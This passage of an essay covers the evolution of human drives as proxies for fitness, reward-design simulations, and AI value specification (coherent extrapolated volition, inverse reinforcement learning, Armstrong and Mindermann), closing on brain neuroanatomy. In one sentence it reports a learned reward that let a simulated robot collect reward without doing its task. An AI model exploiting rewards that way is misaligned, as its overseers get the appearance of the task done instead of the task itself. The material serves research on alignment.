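Together these arguments suggest that selection favors an inborn drive most strongly where people can't learn an act's value in time, and less where they would discover it while pursuing something they already want. Kin detection fits this well, since a child can't learn which cues go with relatedness. The arguments only partly answer how much of human values the genes fix. They don't settle how many drives are inborn, because that depends on what our ancestors could learn.

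### Inborn drives that depend on context

Samuelson and Swinkels developed their model mainly to explain temptation, such as why the same cashews are hard to resist on the table but easy to leave in the pantry. If our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but not the risk of a future famine, it was good for them to trust their own judgement about whether to go hunting, but not about whether to turn down a meal in front of them. A single liking for meat, strong enough to make them eat that meal, would also have sent them on too many dangerous hunts.

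A better arrangement combines a moderate liking for food with discomfort at leaving food that is in view. In one numerical example, the best total push towards accepting an option is 3/8 when it is in view and 1/8 when it isn't. The discomfort of passing it up accounts for the difference of 1/4. Because resisting is unpleasant, it can make sense to avoid a temptation even if one would have resisted it. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that the resulting inner conflict would have been useful even in the environment where it evolved, and isn't an evolutionary mistake.

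Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, make a similar argument about disappointment. Psychologists report that people routinely enjoy what they choose less than they expected to. Robson and Samuelson consider agents whose capacity for satisfaction adjusts to past experience. If these agents foresaw the adjustment, they might make worse choices between present and future. A gap between expected and actual enjoyment reduces this problem.

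These results complicate the dispute about the form of human values, because selection can favour an inborn drive whose strength depends on the setting. We therefore can't tell from context-dependence alone whether a value is learned. If someone wants cashews only when they are on the table, they may have learned the want in that setting, or it may come from an inborn drive of this kind.

### The hungry–thirsty experiment

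Samuelson and Swinkels's agent makes one choice and learns nothing from it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated agents that learn throughout their lives. They searched over reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every relevant state of the agent. For each candidate function, they let agents learn in a range of environments and measured their average fitness. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest average. The agents never receive their fitness score and learn only from the rewards.

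In the main experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, which barriers divide into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These corners are chosen at random for each agent and stay the same for life. The agent can move, eat or drink. After a meal it is not hungry for one time step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average, so the agent has to keep traveling between food and water.

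Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The table compares the best of these functions with each combination's contribution to fitness.

| State of the agent | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
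| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The most important difference is between the first two rows. Both states contribute nothing to fitness, but the best reward function makes it 0.04 worse to be thirsty as well as hungry. Any reward that simply followed fitness would have to treat the two alike. All the reward functions that beat the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. (Singh and colleagues set the last two rows aside when they calculated the penalty, because the agent is so rarely not hungry.)

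The penalty for thirst helps because the agent uses Q-learning, which extends the rule for updating estimates from rewards by adding the estimated value of the state an action leads to. Value therefore spreads backwards from a reward one step at a time. The food is at least five moves from the water, so an agent rewarded only for eating can't learn that drinking is useful until the value of a meal has spread back along the whole route. When thirst is penalised, drinking removes the penalty almost at once.

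Too large a penalty is also harmful. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time than the best one did, but the agent ate too seldom. Reward functions that gave a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else also did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest that a slight negative reward for ordinary hunger helps because it makes untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encourages exploration.

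The best reward reflected what was true in every environment, that water eventually helps the agent to eat. The locations of food and water differed between environments, so the reward couldn't include them and each agent had to learn them. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes a similar division of labour, in which genes make fat taste good and the animal learns where to get it.

### Play and exploration

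The same method can produce something like curiosity. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat right away, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant when a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they could collect food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes was worthwhile.

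Singh and colleagues gave the reward function access to the state of the boxes in advance. Their experiment therefore shows that a drive to open boxes would be useful, but not how genes could specify that drive in a brain that has never encountered a box.

A 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used a planning agent that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on the same square. It built a model of its world from experience and planned as far ahead as it needed to, but the model's predictions depended only on the agent's current position, not on where it had already looked.

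With a reward only for eating, the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because it kept predicting worms where it had found them before. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking an action the agent hadn't recently taken in the same place, the agent ate an average of 408.7 worms.

This result suggests an addition to Yudkowsky's history. In his account, drives such as curiosity persisted after planning evolved because selection couldn't easily remove them. But a planner with a faulty picture of the world may still need them. If early human planners had such a picture, which seems very likely, selection may have favored keeping many of the old rewards even if they had been easy to remove.

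### Good design or clumsy design

Proxies therefore look better in the models than in Yudkowsky's account. The search in the hungry–thirsty experiment compared every candidate on its list and picked the best, so it was far more thorough than natural selection, but the best reward still differed from fitness. We can therefore explain why a limited learner would want water for its own sake without assuming that selection is stupid.

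Selection's reliance on trial and error may still help explain the limits on what an agent knows. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that selection can't give the agent an accurate picture of the world, partly because large brains have biological drawbacks and partly because trial and error is a poor way to build in knowledge. The second reason is close to Yudkowsky's. Any designer would face other limits, since a short life leaves little time to learn and an animal can't be built knowing where the next worm will appear.

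The models explain why selection would add other wants to an interest in fitness, but not why people lack a direct interest in inclusive fitness. Wanting children is close to such an interest but not the same. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent wants success as well as food, and they show that removing its interest in success could only reduce its fitness. The best reward functions in the simulations also kept a reward for eating, which is what fitness consisted of in those worlds.

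The historical argument is stronger here. Our ancestors' brains had no concept of inclusive fitness, so they could not develop a liking for it. The models don't test this, because their agents start with an outcome called success, or a reward for eating, and the question is what else they should want. The models also don't test whether selection could have turned a reward learner into a pure fitness-seeker, because they have only a few adjustable numbers and Yudkowsky's point is about redesigning a whole mind.

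The most plausible position combines the two. Proxies were a good solution for animals that learned from reward and understood little about reproduction. Selection could not start again from scratch, which helps explain why humans still have these proxies even though they can now understand reproduction.

### What happens when the limits go

Selection would favour an agent's proxies less if the agent's limits disappeared. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that judges its chances correctly does not need to like food. Singh and colleagues similarly note that a reward based on fitness would eventually produce the best behaviour if the agent had enough time, a stable environment and a good enough way of learning. They add that fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the time spent learning, so a proxy that speeds up learning could still be useful.

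Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. They used the same corridors, but the agent could always see the worm, which was never more than eight planning steps away. An agent that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its rewards. At intermediate depths, adding a reward for exploring helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. At depths of eight or more, no reward function did better than one that rewarded only eating.

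Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward function at each depth. Their results therefore show what selection would favour in agents of different abilities, but not what happens when an agent becomes more capable and keeps its old rewards. Humans are much closer to the second case, because people learn about nutrition and reproduction far faster than selection can change what they like.

Samuelson and Swinkels's example can be extended to this case. Suppose the agent that evolved a liking of 1/3 for eating now learns that the chance of success without eating is exactly 1/3. Without that liking, it would eat only when p was above 1/3 and would succeed 55.6% of the time. Because it still has the liking, it eats whenever p + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, which is practically always, and succeeds 50% of the time.

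| Agent | No liking for food | Liking of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can't judge q | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Knows q exactly | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The agent does worse after learning the truth, even though its environment hasn't changed, unlike that of the eater whose sweet food became harmful. The liking used to compensate for a mistaken belief. It remains after the belief is corrected, and the agent has no reason to discount it, because eating is one of the things it wants. The agent will now eat knowing that eating is bad for its chances, as a person may eat a second dessert knowing it is unhealthy.

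Over a long enough period, selection might remove such likings. Yudkowsky speculates that after another billion years of natural selection, intelligent creatures might become true fitness maximisers, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. This might happen gradually, since in the model the liking could shrink in small steps. But the likings would stay useful until the agent's judgement at the point of decision was right in every kind of situation.

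People who know why they have a liking can decide how much to trust it. Samuelson and Swinkels think that a pregnant woman's cravings and aversions are some evidence about what is good for the baby, and that unease about a business deal is probably relevant information. The urge to put on twenty pounds before winter deserves less trust because famine has become much less likely. Sex is a different case because its evolutionary purpose is clear but people may not share it. Samuelson and Swinkels see no need to conclude that sex must be good for you because it is fun.

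## What the fragment view implies for specifying values, 2000–2018

On the fragment view, natural selection gave people many desires, some of which now work against inclusive fitness, instead of a single desire for fitness that anyone could state in a sentence. In the 2000s, while considering what goals to give a very capable AI, Yudkowsky concluded from this that human values have no short description, and that a specification missing one important part could lead to a future of almost no worth. Either conclusion would be a good reason not to write out values by hand, so researchers looked for ways to have a machine work them out.

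### Do many drives need a long description?

The description length of something is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million digits of pi would fill a book, but a few lines of code can generate them. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself. The number of human drives therefore doesn't determine how long their description must be. If one rule generated all the drives, writing down that rule would be enough.

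Selection for fitness doesn't determine which drives evolve. Suppose our ancestors met only two kinds of fruit, ripe fruit that was red, sweet and nourishing, and unripe fruit that was green, sour and useless. An animal that liked sweetness and an animal that liked redness would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of descendants. But their descendants would behave differently in a shop that sold red candles and clear syrup. Knowing only that selection favoured fitness, we couldn't tell which preference had spread.

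Kin detection is a real example of this. Hamilton's rule implies that recognising siblings is advantageous, but it doesn't specify how to do it. Researchers had to run studies to discover that people use the sight of their mother with a newborn as a cue, but not the sight of their father with one. In the simulations of foraging agents, the best reward also depended on how far ahead an agent could plan. A rule that generated human drives would have to include the ancestral environment, the limits of ancestral brains and the mutations that happened to arise, so it would no longer be short. This makes Yudkowsky's first conclusion plausible, although nobody knows how far a full list of drives could be compressed.

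The conclusion doesn't really depend on there being many drives. Shard theorists think the inborn rewards are few and crude, but they also think an adult's values reflect decades of experience, and a description of those values might be even longer.

Boredom shows how much detail one value can contain. Yudkowsky discusses it in *In Praise of Boredom*, summarised in MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* (2013). People want to get bored with playing the same level of the same video game, but not with breathing or thinking. They also don't want a change in the shade of the pixels to make it count as a different game. To specify boredom, someone would have to say when two experiences are relevantly the same, which few people could do.

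### Can one omission ruin the result?

Yudkowsky's example of fragility is a mind that has every human value except boredom. It might find the best experience available and replay it forever. Each moment would be pleasant, but most people would think nearly everything worth having was gone. He lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though he admits that making such a list is futile.

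People go on wanting variety after it has stopped being useful, and usefulness alone wouldn't reproduce that. One objection is that boredom would come back by itself, because a mind that has to do science or build spaceships needs to try new things and so would avoid repetition even if it didn't mind it. But such a mind would have no reason to keep exploring once it was confident that it had found the best option. The simulated foragers behaved this way: those that could plan far enough ahead gained nothing from a separate reward for novelty.

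Whether leaving out one part of value is fatal depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a future has one unit of resources, of which a share x goes to happiness and the rest, y = 1 − x, to variety. An agent designed to maximize only happiness will set x = 1 and y = 0. The table shows the result for three ways happiness and variety might combine.

| Value of the future | Best possible | With variety left out | Share kept |
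|---|---|---|---|
| x × y | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| √x + √y | 1.41 | 1 | 71% |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Yudkowsky's example is persuasive because happiness and variety seem to combine more like a product than a sum. Other values probably don't, since a future without chess would be slightly poorer but not worthless. Yudkowsky allows for this, because he claims only that several omissions, not all, would make the future worthless.

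Giving a value the wrong weight is also much less serious than leaving it out. In the first row of the table, an agent that gives happiness one and a half times the weight of variety sets x = 0.6, which makes the future worth 0.24, or 96% of the best possible. An agent with little power also does little damage. If resources start out evenly divided and the agent can move only a tenth of the total, the future is still worth 0.24, even if the agent ignores variety altogether. The fragility claim is therefore strongest for an agent that lacks an essential value and can move all the resources.

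Small differences in values can't all be fatal, or we would have to fear a future shaped by our neighbours, whose values differ from ours in many details. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to think that differences in general are so dangerous either. He says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and such aliens would presumably differ from us in hundreds of other ways. This suggests that a specification could get a great deal wrong and still be worth having, provided it got a few things right, including boredom, which is hard to specify.

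### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) specifies a procedure instead of a list. According to LessWrong's reference page of the same name, an AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would then take its goals from the desires that converged. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts this with programming in a particular moral theory, which he thinks would face many philosophical difficulties and some immediate ethical ones.

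A person may eat a second dessert knowing that it is unhealthy. A list of evolved drives would only record that she likes sugar. The procedure considers whether she would still act on that liking if she understood it fully and were more like the person she wants to be. Nobody has to list her drives in advance, and she may turn out not to want one of them.

The drawback is that somebody has to define the idealisation. Extra knowledge alone might not change a person's behaviour. The agent at the end of the previous section learned the exact odds and kept eating, because eating was one of the things it wanted. The idealisation therefore depends mostly on the condition about who people wish to be, which is much harder to turn into a program than the condition about knowledge.

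The main objection is that people's values might not converge. An older version of LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page lists this among the main problems, along with the difficulty of carrying out the procedure at all. It describes the task as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" with ordinary programming skills. The fragment view gives some reason to expect convergence, because people everywhere have roughly the same evolved drives. But one man may wish he were less jealous while another wishes he were quicker to defend his honour, and more reflection might drive them further apart, leaving the AI without instructions where their desires didn't converge.

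Yudkowsky soon gave up on this version. He had joked in the paper that it would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days. He came to think he had confused two questions: how an AI should begin and whether the resulting world would be a nice place to live.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Such a procedure also needs evidence about what people want now, and the most plentiful evidence is what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function and the learner looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started with the behaviour, assumed it was the best possible, and searched for a reward function that would explain it.

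Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If every action brings a reward of zero, for example, then anything a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, a method they described as a heuristic.

Some of the ambiguity matters in practice. Suppose a man takes the train to a friend's house every Saturday. He may do it because he likes the friend or because he likes trains. Both explanations fit his past behaviour, but they predict different behaviour if the friend moves in next door. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of this research and a parallel field in economics, describes the general problem and a partial remedy. If an observer sees someone act optimally in two sufficiently different environments,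 the behaviour determines the person's rewards up to an added constant.

Real people don't make the same choice every time, so later researchers assumed that people choose well but with some noise. The usual formula is

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, Q(a) is the total reward the person expects to follow from it, and σ measures the noise. The sum runs over all the options. When there are only two, the formula gives

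Q(a) − Q(b) = σ × ln(P(a)/P(b))

If σ = 1, someone who picks tea over coffee on 73% of mornings must value tea about 1 unit more than coffee, because ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Such methods can work well. Rawat and Rust report that one predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data it hadn't used. Another estimated what travellers care about from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

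The formula treats every mistake as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose someone is trying to give up dessert but still eats it on nine evenings out of ten. Since ln 9 is about 2.2, the formula implies that she values dessert more than twice as strongly as the tea drinker values tea. It can't represent that she may regard those nine evenings as failures.

### Three explanations for eating a sweet

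Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and all of her biases. If π is her behaviour, the observer has to find a planner and a reward function such that

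p(R) = π

Their proof covers any behaviour, including that of a person who could leave a sweet on the table and eats it instead.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for leaving it | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants the sweet | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, wants to avoid it | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Eats it whatever the rewards are |

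She eats the sweet under all three explanations, but an observer who wanted to help her would offer more sweets under the first, hide them under the second and do nothing under the third.

More observation would not settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Suppose she also refuses a bitter pill. The pill has a low reward under the rational explanation and a high one under the anti-rational explanation. Under the last explanation, refusing pills is just another thing she does regardless of reward. A change of environment could distinguish the man who likes trains from the man who likes his friend because both were rational, but these three explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment. Any reward function will fit her behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner.

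The same problem appears in Samuelson and Swinkels's model of eating. An agent with a liking of 1/3 for food behaves exactly like one that has no liking for food but thinks its chances without food are lower by 1/3, so an observer can't tell from an agent's choices whether it likes food or is pessimistic about going without it.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When people see someone eat a sweet, they first guess that she wants it, not that she is trying to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not justify this guess because it would favor a worse explanation.

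They measure simplicity by description length. Any planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so together they can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. All three explanations in the table come close to this minimum. If a program already contains her behaviour, the "no preference" explanation needs only an instruction to follow it and a reward of zero for everything. The rational explanation needs one line to give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and another to pick the highest reward. The anti-rational explanation adds two minus signs to the rational one.

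A sensible explanation has to contain much more than this. For the woman trying to give up dessert, it would include how strong her appetite is, how strongly she wishes to stop, and how far her choices depart from her wishes in each setting. Such departures can be oddly specific. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds depending on the order of the questions.

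Suppose, using invented numbers, that her behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the "no preference" explanation takes 1,010 and the sensible one takes 1,200. A standard way to formalise Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, which would make "no preference" 2 to the power of 190 times as probable as the sensible explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Their argument about reversed preferences is stronger. Reversing both the rewards and the planner in any explanation produces another that fits the same behaviour and is almost the same length. Simplicity therefore gives an observer very little reason to prefer a correct account of someone's wishes to its exact opposite. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. One could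 invent a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest, but only by already knowing that explanation.

### What further assumptions would help

People constantly work out what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as acting more or less rationally.

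Two modest assumptions count against the odd explanations of why someone chose a sweet. If people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random, it is unlikely that they are anti-rational and choose what they least want. If people's choices depend on their rewards, we can reject the explanation that they have no preferences. But an observer who makes these assumptions could still conclude that a woman who keeps eating dessert simply wants dessert. To understand her, the observer needs other evidence, such as her regret the next morning or what she says when there is no dessert in front of her. This evidence can mislead too, so the observer has to decide when to trust it.

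An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand but whose opponent, Bob, is behaving as if his were stronger. She stays in. Perhaps she wants to win money and has estimated her chances from the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and has estimated her chances from his confidence. In this situation one goal is the exact reverse of the other, and both lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she stays in when her chances are good or when they are bad. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure stood for her chances, and brains don't come with labels. (Attempts since 2022 to find innate drives in the brain have to deal with this problem.)

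### Can evolutionary history supply the assumptions?

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose starting from what humans share with other mammals. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven identify in all mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and the panic or grief of separation. These systems lie mostly below the cortex. An AI would begin with a rough guess about human values based on these systems and refine it by watching people. Sarma and Hay think a better starting guess would let the AI learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

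In one of their examples, a household robot might correctly work out that the family dog is nutritious but fail to realise that the family loves it. A robot that expected mammals to form attachments would find the love much easier to detect. But some farm animals are both companions and food, and the care system doesn't determine which of them a particular family will eat, so the robot would have to learn this from the family.

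Sarma and Hay are also fairly hopeful that values converge. Two friends seem to disagree if one wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, but if the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, Thai food could satisfy both. Many conflicts between cultures might similarly be over how to satisfy the same basic drives. This is possible, but people who want the same land or the same mate are in conflict because their drives are alike.

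Evolutionary history therefore helps us guess rewards, although it narrows the possibilities without selecting one, as the example of the red and sweet fruit showed. A reward for sugar, for instance, is a much better guess than a reward for the crinkling of the wrapper. Evolutionary history helps much less with planners. Selection favoured ancestors for what they did, and an anti-rational ancestor with reversed rewards would have done the same things as a rational one. Both would have left the same number of descendants, so selection would not have favoured either, just as an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

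Evidence about mechanism, such as the finding that brain reward strengthens the actions that led to it, counts against the anti-rational explanation. Researchers can study this mechanism in other mammals, so Sarma and Hay's interest in shared anatomy may be more useful here than any argument about what the anatomy evolved for. But anyone using this evidence has to assume that what the brain rewards is a good guide to what a person values. Turner thinks reward is usually not the main thing people value, which suggests that it is a rough guide at best.

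Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more ambitious use of evolution, which is to infer what human planners are like from evolutionary history. This could work if many apparent biases were a good use of limited thinking power in ancestral environments, as they might have been. They think the inference would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case", and the fragment view supports this objection.

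Sarma and Hay make only modest claims. They don't equate human values with mammalian ones, and they leave aside the competing theories of emotion. In a follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), they acknowledge major controversies in the sciences they rely on. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) offers, as one possibility among several, another way of dividing up human values, with products of deliberation as a separate part. An AI that started from any of these divisions would need to treat it as provisional.

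### Learning from examples with known goals

Work since 2018 has confirmed that what we infer about people's values depends heavily on our assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that an observer with the wrong model of how people choose will almost always infer the wrong rewards. In some settings, a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the inferred rewards.

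Their own method offers the most promising reply to Armstrong and Mindermann so far. They drop the model of how people choose and train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which somebody already knows the rewards. They prove that with enough data and a suitable network, its guesses approach the best that the behaviour allows.

They tested the method on simulated robot arms, using up to 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations of each. Some demonstrators reached for a point well away from the target. In the extreme case they reached for its mirror image, which is close to the anti-rational person in the table. The network could still infer the goal, because the error was consistent and the network could learn from the examples how to undo it. In a harder test, the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrator only reached towards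 the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards ended up 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the known rewards take the place of normative assumptions. Schwarzer and colleagues had those rewards because the simulated tasks came with them. Nobody has a similar record of what a person values. One could use what people say about themselves, or simple choices they seem unlikely to get wrong, but that assumes these are reliable. The method also requires that people behave in the same ways later as they did in the examples. When the examples didn't cover all the situations the robot later explored, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could collect without doing the task.

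People's behaviour does change, partly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone learn. It starts by assuming only that the learner's average shortfall compared with the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can then discover only the learner's favourite action in each situation. If a child offered a sweet, fruit or bread learns to take the sweet every time, the observer knows that she likes it best, but not whether she prefers the fruit to the bread. The noisy-choice formula would let the observer estimate that too, with an error that depends on how often the child has been in each situation. But to follow the formula exactly, she would already have to know how much she would enjoy each option.

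## What genes can specify in a brain that learns, 2021–2024

Genes can make a child like sweets fairly easily, because sugar receptors sit on the tongue and their signals enter the brain by much the same route in everyone. It is harder to see how genes could make people fear death or love their families, since no sense organ responds to death or family as such. Yudkowsky's list of evolved desires doesn't explain this. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that genes can't attach feelings directly to most of what people think about. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, had raised the same problem a few months earlier, but he thinks genes can do this indirectly.

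### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the striatum and the cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, near the base of the brain. It contains the innate drives and sends out the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

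Byrnes says a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its signals at first help the organism no more often than chance would, and improve only through learning within the organism's lifetime. He compares the cortex to memory, which is very valuable but does nothing for an animal that has no memories yet.

Learning from scratch differs from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate because genes still determine the rules by which the cortex learns, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. These could be very complicated. Byrnes says he would still count the cortex as learning from scratch if it had 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places.

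A behavior learned this way may also be typical of the species. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird tries out sounds, its brainstem rewards the better ones, and it ends up with the same song as the rest of its species. We would reasonably call the song innate, although the bird learned to sing it through a learning algorithm.

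The steering subsystem does its own sensory processing. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects dark shapes expanding overhead, which are often birds of prey, and sets off running. The visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise birds much better than this circuit does. But genes can't connect the cortex's bird-responsive neurons to the escape circuit, because which neurons those will be isn't settled before learning. Byrnes therefore thinks it is good design for the brain to process vision twice, once in each subsystem.

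### The case for a cortex that learns from scratch

If the cortex is useless at birth, other areas must control whatever a newborn does well. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph claim that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Evidence from infants is hard to interpret, though. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, or whether they stick out their tongues at anything interesting. A three-month-old has also had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and some learning may take place in the womb.

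Another argument is based on similarities between areas of the cortex. Adults use these areas for vision, language, planning and much else, yet the areas differ in fairly gradual ways, which suggests that they all run roughly the same algorithm. Learning would explain how one algorithm comes to do such different jobs, much as similar artificial networks can learn to produce text, images or music. The argument depends on how uniform the cortex is, and Byrnes acknowledges that opinions differ on this.

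Byrnes also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. He thinks their fine connections are random. If so, the neurons that receive these mixtures must learn what they mean before using them. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or about eight billion bits, which is less than one bit for every six granule cells. That doesn't prove the wiring is random, because a short rule can generate a long pattern, such as the digits of pi. Fruit flies provide better evidence, since flies with identical genes have different connections in cells that seem to do the same job, though Byrnes isn't sure this holds for vertebrates.

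He is persuaded mainly because he has assumed learning from scratch for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. Other people will find this reason difficult to weigh. He isn't sure how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them discuss the question in these terms, but he expects Tooby, Cosmides and most other evolutionary psychologists to disagree strongly.

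### Inborn structure in vision and smell

A commenter named Jan objected to Byrnes's essay that the visual cortex has considerable structure before an animal sees anything. Many of its neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, and researchers have found such neurons even in animals whose eyelids had been sewn shut from the start. In these animals, signals from the retina also arrived in an orderly map. Animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so Jan asked why natural selection wouldn't have given the cortex a head start in detecting them.

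Byrnes replies that the cortex may learn before birth, perhaps from waves of activity that the retina produces by itself. He adds that an algorithm can be built to find some patterns more easily than others while still having to learn all of them. Jan accepted that a program could learn from scratch and end up working much as the brain does, but still doubted that real brains learn that way.

Smell is a more serious problem for Byrnes than edge detection, which is a long way from valuing anything. The Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* describes how a baby mouse runs from the smell of a fox even if it has never met one. The article links such innate reactions to the cortical amygdala, and learned reactions to smells to the piriform cortex. *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour* (2014) reports that a stereotyped circuit from the olfactory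 bulb, where the brain first receives smells, to the cortical amygdala is necessary for innate attraction and aversion. More recently, *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* found that separate groups of neurons in this part of the mouse brain send signals to different targets, one for attraction and one for aversion. Byrnes had assigned the whole cortex and most of the amygdala to the learning subsystem, which should contain no such circuits.

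He admits the difficulty in *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023). His theory requires smells to reach the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through the cortex or amygdala, and he found only one paper, on rats, reporting a direct connection to the hypothalamus. He gave it a 50% chance of being right. He also thought it 60% likely that further research would lead him to move another part of the amygdala, the medial amygdala, into the steering subsystem. He has since found a second report of a direct connection and a possible route through a little-studied part of the olfactory bulb.

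None of this quite solves the problem. A direct route might carry some innate reactions, but it wouldn't explain why others need the cortical amygdala. The simplest conclusion is that at least one cortex-like area contains inborn wiring that produces useful behaviour. This may be one of the minor exceptions Byrnes allows to his division. It is also close to the senses. A given predator's odour excites the same cells in the olfactory bulb of every member of a species, which gives genes a fixed starting point to build on that they lack for an abstract idea.

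### Why a thought has no fixed address

Turner published his argument in July 2022. Applied to the fear of death, it goes like this:

1. People learn the concept of death during their lives, probably in a cortex whose fine connections start out random.
2. Which neurons come to represent the concept therefore varies from person to person, and nothing settles this in advance.
3. To make the thought of death frightening directly, genes would have to build a circuit that is active when someone thinks about death and inactive when they don't.
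4. That circuit would need a connection to the right neurons, which genes can't specify because the neurons have no predictable address.

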